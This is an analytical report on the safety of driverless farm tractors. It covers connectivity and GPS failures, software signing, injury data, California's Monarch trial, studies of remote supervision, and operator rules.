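A machine that keeps its maps, limits and obstacle detection on board can work without the internet. The industry report behind FarmingUK's article recommends equipment that processes information on board and keeps operating safely when the connection drops. This protects the farmer from a cloud outage or a weak mobile signal, but if a tractor keeps working after losing its link, no one can watch or stop it.

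The maker can instead have the tractor stop after a set time without contact. At 5 miles an hour, a tractor with a ten-second limit travels about 22 metres before it starts to stop. A shorter limit is safer but causes more unnecessary stops where coverage is patchy. A sensible compromise is to let the tractor finish a pass in an empty, fenced field but make it stop at once near a road or footpath.

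Losing the satellite position is harder to work around. Receivers that use several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, may cope better, but during a solar storm all the signals cross the same disturbed atmosphere. According to 24 Канал, the disruption in Poland affected every satellite navigation band, so switching systems would often not have helped.

Wheel sensors and motion sensors can estimate a tractor's position for a while without satellites, but their errors grow with distance. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the tractor is 7 metres off course at the end of a 400-metre pass. An error of that size still allows the tractor to reach a safe stopping place in a large field, but it is far too large for planting between existing rows. Cameras can help by following the rows, but only once the crop is up.

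The same sensors can expose a false position. If the satellite receiver shows the tractor jumping 30 metres in a second while the wheels have turned 2 metres, the software should stop the tractor and alert the farmer. A small, gradual error is harder to detect because it can look like wheel slip.

### Returning to manual work

To fall back on manual operation, a farm needs people to do the work, a cab or another way to drive the machine, a planter that can sow without a satellite position, and some way to keep the rows straight. According to farmdoc daily, satellite guidance let makers build planters too wide for physical row markers. The farms that gained most from guidance may therefore also find it hardest to work without it.

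Farms may also not have enough drivers. At U.S. Sugar, one operator supervises five tractors, so if the autonomous functions failed and that person drove one, the other four would stand idle. On a small farm, relying on a driver would slow planting. Pottinger's small planter covers about 80 acres in a 20-hour day, but a driver working 12 hours would cover about 48. Planting Pottinger's 840 acres of corn would then take 17 and a half days instead of ten and a half.

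Irrigation is easier to run by hand, as long as the valves still have handles and someone knows where they are. Farms could check both by practising for a day each spring.

### Signed updates and limits on remote commands

The maker signs each software update by using a secret key to attach a digital signature. The machine checks the signature before installing the update and rejects it if someone without the key created or altered it. However, someone who steals the key can sign a tampered update, and a genuine update with a mistake in it passes the check on every machine.

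Releasing an update in stages limits how many machines a faulty update can reach. If the maker sends it to 10 of 1,000 machines for a week and the fault appears on 5% of machine-days, the chance of finding it before the other 990 receive the update is about 97% (1 − 0.95⁷⁰). A fault that appears only during planting would not show up in a January trial, so farmers also need a way to refuse updates in their busiest weeks and return to the previous version.

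Remote commands that lock farm machines need limits. A manufacturer could have the lock take effect only once a machine is standing still, require two employees to approve it, and cap the number of machines that anyone can lock in an hour. With a cap of five, an intruder would need more than eight days to lock 1,000 tractors, which gives the manufacturer time to notice. The cap has to be enforced by a system that the intruder can't also change, and it doesn't protect an owner whose machine the manufacturer itself locks during a dispute.

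Signing also creates a problem if the maker closes, because the tractors will keep rejecting unsigned software, including fixes written by owners or independent mechanics. A buyer can reduce that risk by asking for a contract under which a third party holds the signing key and service documents and releases them if the company stops supporting its machines.

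## Injury records and hours of operation

Tractors and harvesters injured people long before driverless versions existed. Records of those accidents show which injuries removing the driver would prevent, and they provide an injury rate that driverless machines would have to improve on.

### How ordinary tractors injure people

In December 2021 Monarch Tractor asked California to let tractors run without an operator on board. It argued that tractor accidents cause about a third of farm deaths, and that agriculture has roughly 40% more deaths per 100,000 workers than any other industry. *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) lists both figures as the company's assertions. Monarch also called rollovers the leading cause of tractor injuries and deaths, according to *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), a review by Cal/OSHA, the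 state's workplace-safety agency.

If rollovers cause half of tractor deaths, which make up a third of all farm deaths, an empty cab would prevent about one farm death in six. Some of these deaths could be prevented with the driver still aboard. Monarch's tractor had a rollover-protection roof, would not run unless the driver wore the seat belt, and shut itself off before it tilted too far.

Removing the driver from the tractor would clearly have prevented the death in WorkSafe Queensland's *Worker sustained fatal injuries when tractor veered over an embankment and rolled*. It would probably have made no difference to the worker in WorkSafe Queensland's *Workplace incident*, whose legs were trapped by a vegetable harvester in January 2026 while a team was picking, because the team would still have been there.

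In other cases the driver had already left the controls. WorkSafe Queensland's *Worker fatally crushed by planting machine* describes a man who got off a moving tractor in 2019 and walked to the front wheel of the planting machine it was towing. None of the six people sitting on that machine could see him when the wheel crushed him. Four months earlier, a tractor apparently rolled over a man who was under it refilling its spray tanks, according to the agency's *Worker fatally run over by tractor he was operating*. *Accident Report Detail*, from the US federal safety agency OSHA, describes a 1991 case in which a driver stepped down from a slow-moving tractor to move a rock, tripped, and went under the wheel.

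Driverless machines still need people to refill tanks and move rocks. A perception system might have stopped the tractor in the 1991 case, since the man fell in front of it. Of the other two men, one was beside a towed machine and the other was under a tractor, both places that sensors on the cab roof may not cover. Preventing those deaths requires a lock that keeps the wheels still while anyone is working on the machine.

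Removing the driver also does nothing to protect people on foot. Berg points out that workers who harvest lettuce and broccoli or lay irrigation pipe walk alongside tractors and trailers. Without a driver, they lose someone who might have seen them stumble. The case for driverless work is stronger for spraying, because the driver is often the only person nearby and would no longer be exposed to the chemicals. Accident figures alone understate this benefit because they don't include illness from years of pesticide exposure.

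### Few records of driverless accidents

California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board convened a committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and academics to examine driverless tractors. The committee found almost no hard data on injuries, in California or abroad, according to Agri-Pulse, a farm-policy news service. The main reason is that accident reports don't separate these machines from ordinary tractors. Six years earlier, the board's *Proposed Petition Decision Petition File No. 571* had also found very little data for establishing a safety record.

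Shutske, who addressed the committee, says that the coding system for US workplace injuries has only recently changed to identify accidents involving farm robots and autonomous machines. The new codes help only if the person reporting the accident mentions that the machine was driving itself. OSHA's account of the 1991 accident is four sentences long and omits the tractor's make and model. If a similar report described a driverless tractor today, a clerk could easily file it as an ordinary tractor accident.

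An ordinary tractor accident can also be mistaken for one involving an autonomous machine. SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File* reports that a "driverless" tractor hit and killed a 73-year-old man in Kansas. The tractor was an Allis-Chalmers 190, a model from the 1960s, and it almost certainly rolled or drove off with nobody at the controls. A reader would naturally assume that software was steering, because the same publisher's *Driverless Tractor Safety Meeting Kit* is about self-driving equipment.

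Confirmed injuries caused by self-driving farm machines are hard to find, but injury records are so poor that this is weak evidence that none have happened.

Complaints from owners are easier to find, including several from Monarch's customers. Patrick O'Connor, who runs an organic vineyard, said that his tractor veered off straight paths, damaged his vines and "was actually quite dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California’s wine industry* (2026). Walter Duflock of the Western Growers Association had heard secondhand that the tractors bumped into things and didn't stop fast enough. An Idaho dealer that paid more than $770,000 for ten of the tractors claims in a lawsuit that they couldn't run autonomously at all. The newspaper reports no injuries, so none of these events would enter an injury register, although a tractor that leaves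 its row could also hit a person.

### The Monarch trial

California had a chance to collect better data when Cal/OSHA approved a trial of three Monarch tractors at two vineyards in August 2021. The approval letter, which Berg attaches to his review, divides the trial into stages. In the first, a trained operator stayed on the tractor for at least 500 hours and at least a year. In the second, the tractor could run with no one aboard for another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, while someone on site watched its video and could stop it. A third stage would have allowed driverless work with the same kind of monitoring and a report every six months.

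The letter defines a close call as an event in which a person has to move quickly because the tractor seems about to hit them. Monarch could advance to the next stage only if there had been no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents.

Other conditions protected the workers but also made the test easier. The tractors could go no faster than 3.1 miles an hour and had to stay off the slopes at one of the vineyards. Everyone entering the field had to wear a high-visibility vest. Workers could not lie down or sleep there, and could not wear headphones except for work. In earlier tests, detection systems missed people lying down far more often than people in ordinary poses, so even a perfect result would not have covered some of the people most at risk.

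On 17 February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff found during a visit that the workers were no longer in the field where the tractors were being tested. Berg writes that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to see whether a tractor could avoid workers. He doesn't say who moved them or why, but one close call could have delayed the whole programme, so Monarch had a strong reason to keep people away.

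Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of humans and no injuries. That is about 69 detections an hour, so the tractors were probably detecting the same few people repeatedly, perhaps including the trial's own staff. Cal/OSHA had counted 500 hours that Monarch ran before the approval toward the first stage, and it did not allow tractors to run with nobody aboard until January 2022. If those 500 hours are among the 590, somebody was sitting on the tractor for most of the reported time.

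Berg judged that there was too little data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator, and recommended denying Monarch's request. Three weeks later Kernazitskas, who worked for the standards board rather than Cal/OSHA, recommended granting it, but only to the extent of setting up an advisory committee. He thought common rules on signs, alarms and testing were worth developing because companies were already using such machines. The board denied the request in 2022 and did not set up a committee until later.

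Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that board members and Cal/OSHA staff later criticised the trial for producing too little data, although Cal/OSHA had set the data collection requirements. Published results from the later stages are hard to find. The approval was due to expire in August 2026, four months after Monarch shut its headquarters.

### What accident-free hours prove

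Suppose a machine causes injuries at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n hours without any is:

P(no injuries) = e^(−rn)

A high rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is the one that gives a clean run 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, and therefore:

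highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

For Monarch's 590 hours, that is one injury every 197 hours. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so the record does not rule out a rate of ten injuries per working year. The tractor may have been far safer than that, but the trial was too short to tell.

Suppose an industry has 20 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers. Those workers put in 200 million hours a year, so the rate is one death per 10 million hours. Showing that a machine has a lower death rate would take about 30 million hours without a death. At the industry's rate, that many hours would bring three deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

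The table applies the rule to several records, assuming in each case that every hour was driverless and nobody got hurt.

| Record | Hours | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch's figures from the trial | 590 | One injury per 197 hours |
| All customer hours that Monarch's co-founder claimed | 130,000 | One per 43,000 hours |
| 300 Sabanto kits, each working 600 hours in a year | 180,000 | One per 60,000 hours |
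| Needed to show less than one death per 10 million hours | 30,000,000 | One death per 10 million hours |

The second row is generous, because many of those tractors probably had a driver most of the time. The 600 hours in the third row are an assumption, equal to thirty 20-hour days. At that pace, Sabanto's fleet would need 167 years.

The target in the last row is also rough because it is based on deaths of every kind per hour of work. A fair comparison would use only tractor deaths per hour of tractor use, but injury records don't include how long ordinary tractors run each year.

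The rule also assumes that the machine stays the same. A machine with retrained detection software is strictly a new machine, and hours logged before the retraining are only partial evidence about it. Cal/OSHA's approval required the same safety hardware and software on all three Monarch tractors, and a report of any upgrade to the neural network. No maker will freeze its software for decades to collect 30 million hours, so deaths alone can't settle the question in time to be useful.

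Less serious events can provide some of the evidence sooner. If a type of near miss happens once every 1,000 hours, a new design can show an improvement with about 3,000 hours without one, which five tractors could log in a season. This helps only if the near misses have the same causes as the deaths. A tractor's record of stopping in time for adults in the open may not show how well it detects a child in tall grass.

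### Counting encounters instead of hours

Shutske objects that hours of operation don't show what a machine encountered. Suppose one tractor works 10,000 hours in remote fields and encounters two people, while another works 100 hours beside a harvest crew and has 3,000 separate encounters. Neither hurts anyone. Measured by hours, the first record looks a hundred times better. But two encounters without injury are compatible with a tractor that hits three out of four people it encounters, while 3,000 put the plausible upper limit on that rate at one in 1,000.

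The 3,000 must be real encounters. Forty detections of one supervisor standing at the gate count as one at most. A useful record would therefore give the closest distance between person and machine, the machine's speed, how much of the person was visible, and whether the machine stopped or the person jumped aside, so that a worker's quick reflexes aren't counted as a success for the software.

In its approval letter, Cal/OSHA already asks for much of what such a form would record, including the job, the ground and weather conditions, and the cause of the failure for each close call. The letter's list of causes includes crops or dust hiding the person, blocked or misaligned sensors, poor light, rough terrain and a computer that responded too slowly. With enough completed forms, an analyst could see whether misaligned cameras or tall weeds cause more close calls.

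A machine can't log a person it failed to detect, so some of the records have to come from people. The letter requires that workers be trained to report close calls to the company running the trial. It also lets Cal/OSHA interview them in private. The interviews matter because a seasonal worker may not want to report something that could halt the employer's project.

Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture* describes several practical problems with collecting such data that committee members raised at their first meeting. Emily Bryson of the state's pesticide department said that agencies couldn't sift that much data, and that it might be obsolete by the time they had it. Yancy Yap of Cal/OSHA asked how anyone could review machines that combine parts from several manufacturers. Such combinations also complicate Shutske's proposal to pool records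 by job and type of sensor. Two tractors may carry the same lidar, but if one has better software or a clearer view past its tool, its good record is weak evidence that the other is safe.

Shutske told the meeting that participants in farm-robot safety workshops in 2022 and 2024 had proposed federal support for research on collecting such data. That support could relieve the state of some of the work. The results would also be easier to accept if an independent party handled the data. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors AC* (2025) lists evidence the committee could use, including nationally recognised statistics, peer-reviewed studies and data validated by a third party, so a manufacturer's own log would need an outside check.

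John Deere's Igino Cafiero suggested that simulation could fill some of the gaps. Although a simulator can safely put a virtual child in front of a tractor a million times, it can't establish how often children are in that position on real farms, which the injury records don't show either.

### The comparison with driverless mining trucks

Nick Tindall of AEM, the equipment makers' association, told California's board that driverless mining trucks had covered more than nine million miles, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is 600,000 hours. If nobody had been hurt, the highest plausible rate would be one injury per 200,000 hours. The 600,000 hours are a much better record than any farm machine has, but still a fiftieth of the 30 million hours.

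A longer record from the mines would improve the figure, but mines would still differ from farms. Shutske considers mining and construction the closest comparisons to farming, partly because they began with slow, controlled trials in tightly defined spaces. A mining company can control who enters the area where its trucks drive and train everyone who does. The trucks also run on bare haul roads, where no crop can hide a person.

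The mining record is therefore decent evidence that heavy driverless vehicles can work safely where the operator keeps people out. A fenced field of corn stubble is fairly close to that, but in a vineyard at harvest the pickers have to be in the rows, and their number changes from day to day. The nine million miles on haul roads would include few encounters comparable to meeting a picker crouched under a vine.

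### Waiting for data or allowing use

Farm groups argue that the data is missing because of the ban. California still requires a human operator, and Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?*, describes how the rule hinders the use of machines that treat organic vines with ultraviolet light instead of spray. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers wants the state to allow autonomous machines for an interim period while it builds its own data set. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called autonomous vehicles "the ultimate engineering control" in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, because removing the operator removes the hazard. That is true of hazards to the operator, but the argument doesn't cover people walking behind the machine.

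Makers and investors also say that delay could put small companies out of business. Connie Bowen of the investment firm Farmhand Ventures told the board that start-ups raise money on 18-month timelines and can't wait a year or more for a permit before earning anything. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, which makes driverless tractor systems, also opposed the new restrictions that the board's staff had outlined. Both companies stand to gain from looser rules, but start-ups do face this problem, and if only large manufacturers could afford to comply, fewer kinds of machines would be tested.

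Unions draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers argued that a tractor without a human safety operator on board poses a "very significant" risk to workers in front of or behind it. Opponents also asked the board what would happen if a sensor broke, the connection failed, or the remote operator needed the bathroom. Rob Carrion, who represents a union of equipment operators and sat on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses to support better decisions.

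The growers are right that a ban on driverless work around people prevents the state from learning how safe that work is. But the committee found almost no injury data from the other US states and countries that already allow these machines. Allowing them evidently isn't enough to produce records, because nobody has to keep them. The board was short of the same data in 2019, so waiting hasn't helped either.

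Testing a self-driving tractor among real workers, with a trained operator aboard who can brake, would address much of what concerns both sides. The operator would record every intervention, and the workers would report close calls to someone other than their employer. The operator would still face the risks of rollovers and chemicals, so it would make sense to start with mowing on level ground. One harvest of testing could supply the encounters with workers that the Monarch trial lacked. To avoid another trial without such encounters, a close call should lead to an investigation and a repair without automatically ending the company's progress.

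## Studies of people who supervise farm machines remotely

An operator on a tractor can reach the brake. But on many farms that use driverless machines, the person in charge is in an office, in another cab or at home, and learns about a problem from a screen or phone. That person is an effective safeguard only if they notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

Researchers have mostly tested remote supervision in simulators, often with university volunteers instead of farmers. Supervision is also a small part of research on how people work with farm robots. Most of the studies reviewed in *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* deal with detecting targets such as fruit. In a rare outdoor test, 30 people used eight interfaces to steer a robot sprayer through a vineyard (Hadzilacos, 2017). But steering keeps a person busy, unlike waiting for an alarm.

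### Noticing an alert and understanding it

Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, tested how quickly 25 people noticed alerts. The participants sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory and searched the web for answers to farming questions while a second screen showed a simulated sprayer. When a fault occurred, they got a visual alert with either a sound or a wristband vibration, and pressed a button when they noticed it. They did this once in a quiet cab and once with recorded engine noise.

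The average response took about 2.5 seconds in all four conditions. The researchers recommend vibration, partly because people responded to it faster in the quiet cab. The difference was only 34 milliseconds, in which a tractor at 20 km/h travels 19 centimetres. In a later experiment, reported in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025), people with no farming experience responded faster to sound. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose between vibration and sound.

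The 2.5 seconds matter much more, because a tractor at 20 km/h covers 13.9 metres in that time and, with the braking assumed earlier, another 7.7 metres before it stops. The total of 21.6 metres is about twice the 10.5 metres it needs when software starts braking after half a second. The real distance would be longer, because pressing the button only acknowledges the alert, and the video and the stop command also take time to travel. A remote supervisor is too slow to be the main protection for someone who steps in front of a machine.

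Ezeagba also tested whether people understood the warnings. One group of 25 had to identify which part of the sprayer a warning was about and whether that part was working normally. Another 25 had to judge how urgent the problem was.

| Type of warning | Condition misidentified | Urgency misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured letters on the screen | 5 of 150 (3%) | 24 of 225 (11%) |
| Sound | 20 of 150 (13%) | 86 of 225 (38%) |
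| Vibration | 36 of 150 (24%) | 112 of 225 (50%) |

The possible answers included checking a nozzle at the next refill and stopping immediately because it was completely blocked. A supervisor who mistakes the second case for the first leaves a strip of the field unsprayed. But the sounds and vibrations identified the sprayer's parts in Morse code, which participants had only just learned, so the results are better evidence about unfamiliar codes than about sound in general.

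Supervisors do not need to learn a code if robots report problems in spoken words. In *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022) had 13 people supervise five small simulated robots while solving word-search puzzles. The robots failed 15 times per run and reported each failure through coded noises (a taxi horn meant the yellow robot), short phrases such as "Error at red", full sentences or only the screen. Participants liked the short phrases best, and the team thinks these may also have helped people complete more of the puzzle.

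The study had 13 participants, so it is only modest evidence. The task also needed little judgement, because each type of failure had one correct command, which participants had in front of them. The researchers acknowledge that software could easily have given those commands.

### Adding video and more machines

A driver gets a lot of information without looking at a display. For example, Ezeagba notes that combine operators can hear when the threshing unit is overloaded. Mann, Edet and colleagues argue in *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* that a remote supervisor would probably value such information too.

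Video can help remote supervisors identify machine faults. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, asked 20 people with no farming experience to identify sprayer faults, such as a blocked nozzle or a boom at the wrong height. Each ten-minute trial contained eight faults. Participants correctly identified 126 of 160 faults using indicators alone (a 21% error rate) and 150 of 160 when they also had video of the left and right booms (6%).

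Participants did not respond faster with video. Their average response took 3.0 seconds with it and 2.9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the thesis concludes that video made them faster. Three-quarters of the participants wanted video only when they asked for it, and a quarter felt that it made the machine's condition harder to understand.

The video was recorded, so it never froze or arrived late. Live video from a farm can be delayed, and Nunoo cites measurements showing that the delay grows markedly with resolution. A supervisor may need high resolution to see a blocked nozzle but a short delay to see in time that a person is walking towards the sprayer.

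The best available experiment on the effect of adding machines used generic simulated robots instead of farm machines. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) analysed how 21 people, mostly students, supervised three or six robots on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to leave its path. If nobody redirected it within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped completely.

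When the screen displayed a warning beside each robot in trouble, people reacted about as quickly with six robots as with three. With six robots, removing the warnings slowed reactions by about two seconds and raised the median number of complete stops per run from zero to two. Good alerts can therefore help people supervise more robots without reacting more slowly.

They can't make up for more work. This experiment didn't test the effect of more work, because one of the robots left its path every five seconds whether there were three or six. On a farm, doubling the number of machines would normally double the number of stops.

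### Why delays grow before the hour is full

If each machine stops 1.5 times an hour and each stop takes five minutes of the supervisor's time, eight machines will stop 12 times an hour and take up the full 60 minutes. Four machines will take up half the hour.

If the stops were evenly spaced, nobody would have to wait. But stops come at irregular times, so even with four machines, about half of them happen while the supervisor is dealing with another one. If stops are random and each takes exactly five minutes, the average wait before the supervisor gets to a machine is:

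wait = 2.5 minutes × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Machines | Share of the hour filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 6 | 75% | 7.5 minutes |
| 7 | 88% | 17.5 minutes |
| 8 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Adding a seventh machine to six more than doubles the time a stopped machine waits for the supervisor, because it cuts the supervisor's free time from 15 minutes an hour to 7.5. The supervisor needs that time to catch up after several machines stop close together.

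The formula overstates the delay when the supervisor is very busy, because a machine that is waiting for help can't stop again. If the 1.5 stops are counted per hour of running, one supervisor keeps an average of 6.4 out of eight machines running, compared with 7.1 if each machine had its own supervisor. A farmer who is short of staff might gladly accept that loss.

If the machine has stopped safely with its tools off, the wait only delays the work. But a planter that sends an alert about a blocked tube and keeps driving will leave more of the row unsown while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

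Some stops also require someone to go to the field. In the simulation by Kamboj and colleagues, this was true of one of the three types of failure, which covered problems such as a completely blocked path. If one stop in three takes 20 minutes because of the drive, the average rises from five minutes to ten, and four machines take up the supervisor's whole hour.

Robotics researchers use a similar calculation, called the fan-out model, to estimate how many robots one person can manage. In this example, a machine runs for 35 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, so the limit is (35 + 5) ÷ 5 = 8. Bahodi and colleagues cite research on unmanned vehicles in which the number one person could manage fell by 36% to 67% once the model included waiting time, which includes the time people need to understand the new situation when they switch between vehicles. A similar reduction here would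 lower the limit to between three and five machines.

U.S. Sugar's ratio of five tractors per operator would be at the top of that range if the tractors stopped this often. Without a published count of stops, it is impossible to tell whether the operator has plenty of spare time or almost none.

### Long shifts with little to do

The experiments kept people much busier than a reliable tractor would. Nunoo's participants dealt with eight faults in ten minutes, and each run with the generic robots lasted two and a half minutes. These results can't show how well someone pays attention in the ninth hour of a shift after six hours without an alert.

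Bahodi and colleagues recruited 22 people, one of whom chose to watch the robots without ever intervening. The team reasonably left that person out of the analysis, so the reaction times describe only people who were willing to act, although a farm might unknowingly have a supervisor who never intervenes.

Farm studies of long shifts are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from cars. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*, participants took a five-minute reaction test after supervising a self-driving car and after driving manually. In the drives without music, 72% reacted more slowly after supervising than after driving. The average reaction time was 318 milliseconds after supervising and 302 after driving in one group, and 294 and 273 in the other. Only the second group's difference was statistically significant,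 and the first group had just nine people.

A delay of about 20 milliseconds hardly matters, since a tractor at 20 km/h travels only about 11 centimetres in that time. Lapses in attention also became more common, and these are more worrying. If a supervisor dozes off for 30 seconds, the same tractor travels 167 metres.

Too many alerts cause the opposite problem. With 12 stops an hour, a supervisor gets 120 alerts in a ten-hour shift. If dust or weeds cause nearly all of them, the supervisor may be tempted to restart the machine without checking the picture. But one alert could be for a worker lying in the crop, and it might look the same on the phone as the others. A quick response may mean that the supervisor has stopped checking the pictures, so an employer who rewards fast restarts could make the work more dangerous.

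### What constant attendance costs

Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, looked for the most profitable level of supervision for a farmer when the law doesn't set one. They say autonomous farming can reduce production costs, but may often cost more than conventional farming if the law requires someone on site all the time. Even without a legal requirement, more supervision can be profitable when the robots or the job need frequent help, for example when a robot keeps getting stuck.

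Paying someone to watch a robot constantly can cost more than paying a tractor driver because many robots are small and slow. Pottinger's driverless planter in Kentucky covers about 4 acres an hour, so planting 840 acres takes 210 hours. At the same speed, one of the 40-foot planters he sold would take 105 hours. If someone had to watch the small planter throughout, labour at $25 an hour would cost $5,250, compared with $2,625 for a driver in the larger tractor. The smaller machine could still save money on equipment.

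If the rule lets one person watch five machines, a large farm can spread the cost of supervision and pay $5 per machine-hour, while a farm with one machine pays the full $25. Economic modelling for the United Kingdom suggests that constant on-site supervision would remove almost all the benefit for small and medium farms and increase the advantage of larger ones.

The effect depends on what the person may do while supervising. A farmer who can mix chemicals or repair a fence nearby loses much less than one who has to watch a screen. It also depends on whether neighbours may share a supervisor. Five small farms with one machine each could pay the same $5 an hour if one person could legally supervise all five machines and reach them quickly enough.

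### What farmers say and what they do

Edet (2021), in *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, surveyed farmers and spraying contractors. They said they were willing to accept an automated sprayer once one was on sale, but this doesn't show how many would buy one or leave it to work alone.

Edet also interviewed people who design automated systems. They described four places a supervisor could be: in the field, close to it, in the farm office or away from the farm. The position close to the field came first in a ranking exercise. From there, the supervisor could do other work but still reach the machine quickly.

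There is much less evidence of what farmers actually do. Pottinger checked less often over time, while Jackson of CNH describes farmers who can't stop watching the camera view. Both accounts could be true, because trust may grow after weeks without trouble. But accounts from one farmer and one company executive aren't enough to show what is typical.

Makers could measure this behaviour instead of asking about it. An app that sends alerts could also record how long each one goes unanswered and whether the supervisor opened the video before restarting the machine. Comparing records from April and September would show whether supervisors check less as the season goes on.

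Surveys of the people who work beside these machines are harder to find. Unions in California have raised plausible objections, but these don't show how many workers share them or what would make those workers feel safe. A survey run by their employer might not show this either, because seasonal workers who want to be rehired have a reason not to criticize the employer's machines.

### Skills that go unused

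Ezeagba points out that people who supervise a task are often less aware of the situation than people who do it, and can become worse at taking over when the automation fails. A farm's official backup may therefore be a supervisor who hasn't planted a field without automation for five years.

Handing over decisions could cause a similar loss. Someone who decides when to irrigate has to know which corner of the field dries out first and how the leaves look before the crop suffers. If a controller makes that decision for several seasons, the farmer may stop checking these signs, and a new employee may never learn them. If a probe then fails, there may be nobody confident enough to overrule the controller.

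Measurements of this loss on farms are hard to find, and the loss may not always happen. A farmer who no longer spends ten hours a day driving could spend some of that time walking the fields and get to know them better. The outcome depends on how the farmer uses the time, so it can't be predicted from the number of hours saved alone.

As an inexpensive check, the farmer could write down a watering decision once a week before looking at the controller's. If a badly calibrated probe made the controller water almost twice as often as the crop needed, a farmer who still knew the field would probably notice the disagreement and dig a hole to check the soil moisture. If the controller turned out to be right, the farmer would have found an error in their own judgement.

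### For and against requiring someone to watch

The best argument for a human supervisor is that people can recognise problems the designers never listed. Nunoo's participants made fewer mistakes when they could see the spray as well as the indicators. People are also well suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a blocked path is safe to cross. Pottinger's tractor already stops between fields until he confirms from the pictures that the way is clear.

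The argument against constant watching is that it is expensive and that a bored watcher adds little to an independent automatic stop, meaning one with its own sensor, computer and connection to the brakes. If the main detection system misses one person in 1,000, a watcher who catches half of those misses in time reduces the rate to one in 2,000. An independent stop isn't affected by fatigue, and one that catches 90% of the misses reduces the rate to one in 10,000.

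A watcher who caught half of the misses that remain after the independent stop would still be useful, because the rate would fall to one in 20,000. But these numbers are invented, and half is probably too high. The watcher usually sees the field through the machine's own cameras, so mud on a lens or tall maize can hide a child from both the machine and the watcher. The watcher also needs seconds to react.

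No experiment described here measured how many such misses a supervisor catches during a normal working day. A maker could measure this over several weeks by inserting recorded hazards into the video at random times, while the real machine stands still, and counting how many the supervisor stops for.

Until someone does that, a duty to approve particular actions has more support than a duty to watch a screen. A supervisor could be required to check the pictures before a machine restarts, crosses a track or enters a field where people may be working, while an independent system stops the machine if anyone appears suddenly. The machine would stay where it is until someone answered. If the supervisor fell asleep, the farm would lose some working time, but the tractor would not start moving towards anyone.

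## What laws and safety rules require

Lawmakers can require a person at the machine, a person who can step in from a distance, or proof before sale that the machine is safe. California requires someone at the controls whenever workers could be in the machine's way. From January 2027, the European Union will require remote supervision and make manufacturers meet safety requirements before sale. US federal farm-safety rules don't mention driverless equipment, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Board Staff Evaluation* (2022), so most American farms have only general duties to protect workers.

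### California's operator rule

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace-safety code, which dates from the 1970s, requires self-propelled equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power, as quoted in Precision Farming Dealer. Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines. A driverless tractor removes both dangers, but the rule still helps people on foot, because a driver may see them.

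One exception lets the operator stay off the machine. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Board Staff Review* (2019), the operator must be within 10 feet of the controls and able to use them without climbing over anything, and the machine can't go faster than 2 miles an hour. This allows an operator to walk beside slow equipment, but not to supervise it from an office.

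The operator rule applies on farms but not in parks or along roadsides. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls this absurd, because similar machines already work there without a rider. He has a point, but farm crews often have to work close to a machine all day, while a groundskeeper can close a sports field for an hour.

### Two rejected petitions

In November 2018, the equipment makers' association AEM asked California's standards board to let operators run automated equipment without being on it, as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The request set no limits on speed, distance or detection, so those instructions would in effect have become the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) refused, mainly because there was so little safety data. Its staff had listed questions for an advisory committee, such as how to make sure safety features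 work in real conditions and whether injuries need special reporting. The board didn't set up a committee for another five years.

Monarch Tractor's petition of December 2021 was much more detailed. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the company proposed that:

- the manufacturer certify that it had tested the technology in stages
- farms post signs at every entrance, visible from 50 feet by day or night
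- the tractor detect people and stay inside its working area
- the tractor have emergency-stop buttons on both sides and at the rear
- the tractor stop completely before anyone came within 7 feet of it.

The 7-foot limit was achievable for Monarch's own tractor, which The Robot Report says could go no faster than 3 miles an hour in autonomous mode. With the half-second delay and the braking assumed in the earlier examples, it would stop in 1.1 metres. To stop 7 feet from someone walking towards it at 1 m/s, it would have to detect them from about 4.4 metres away.

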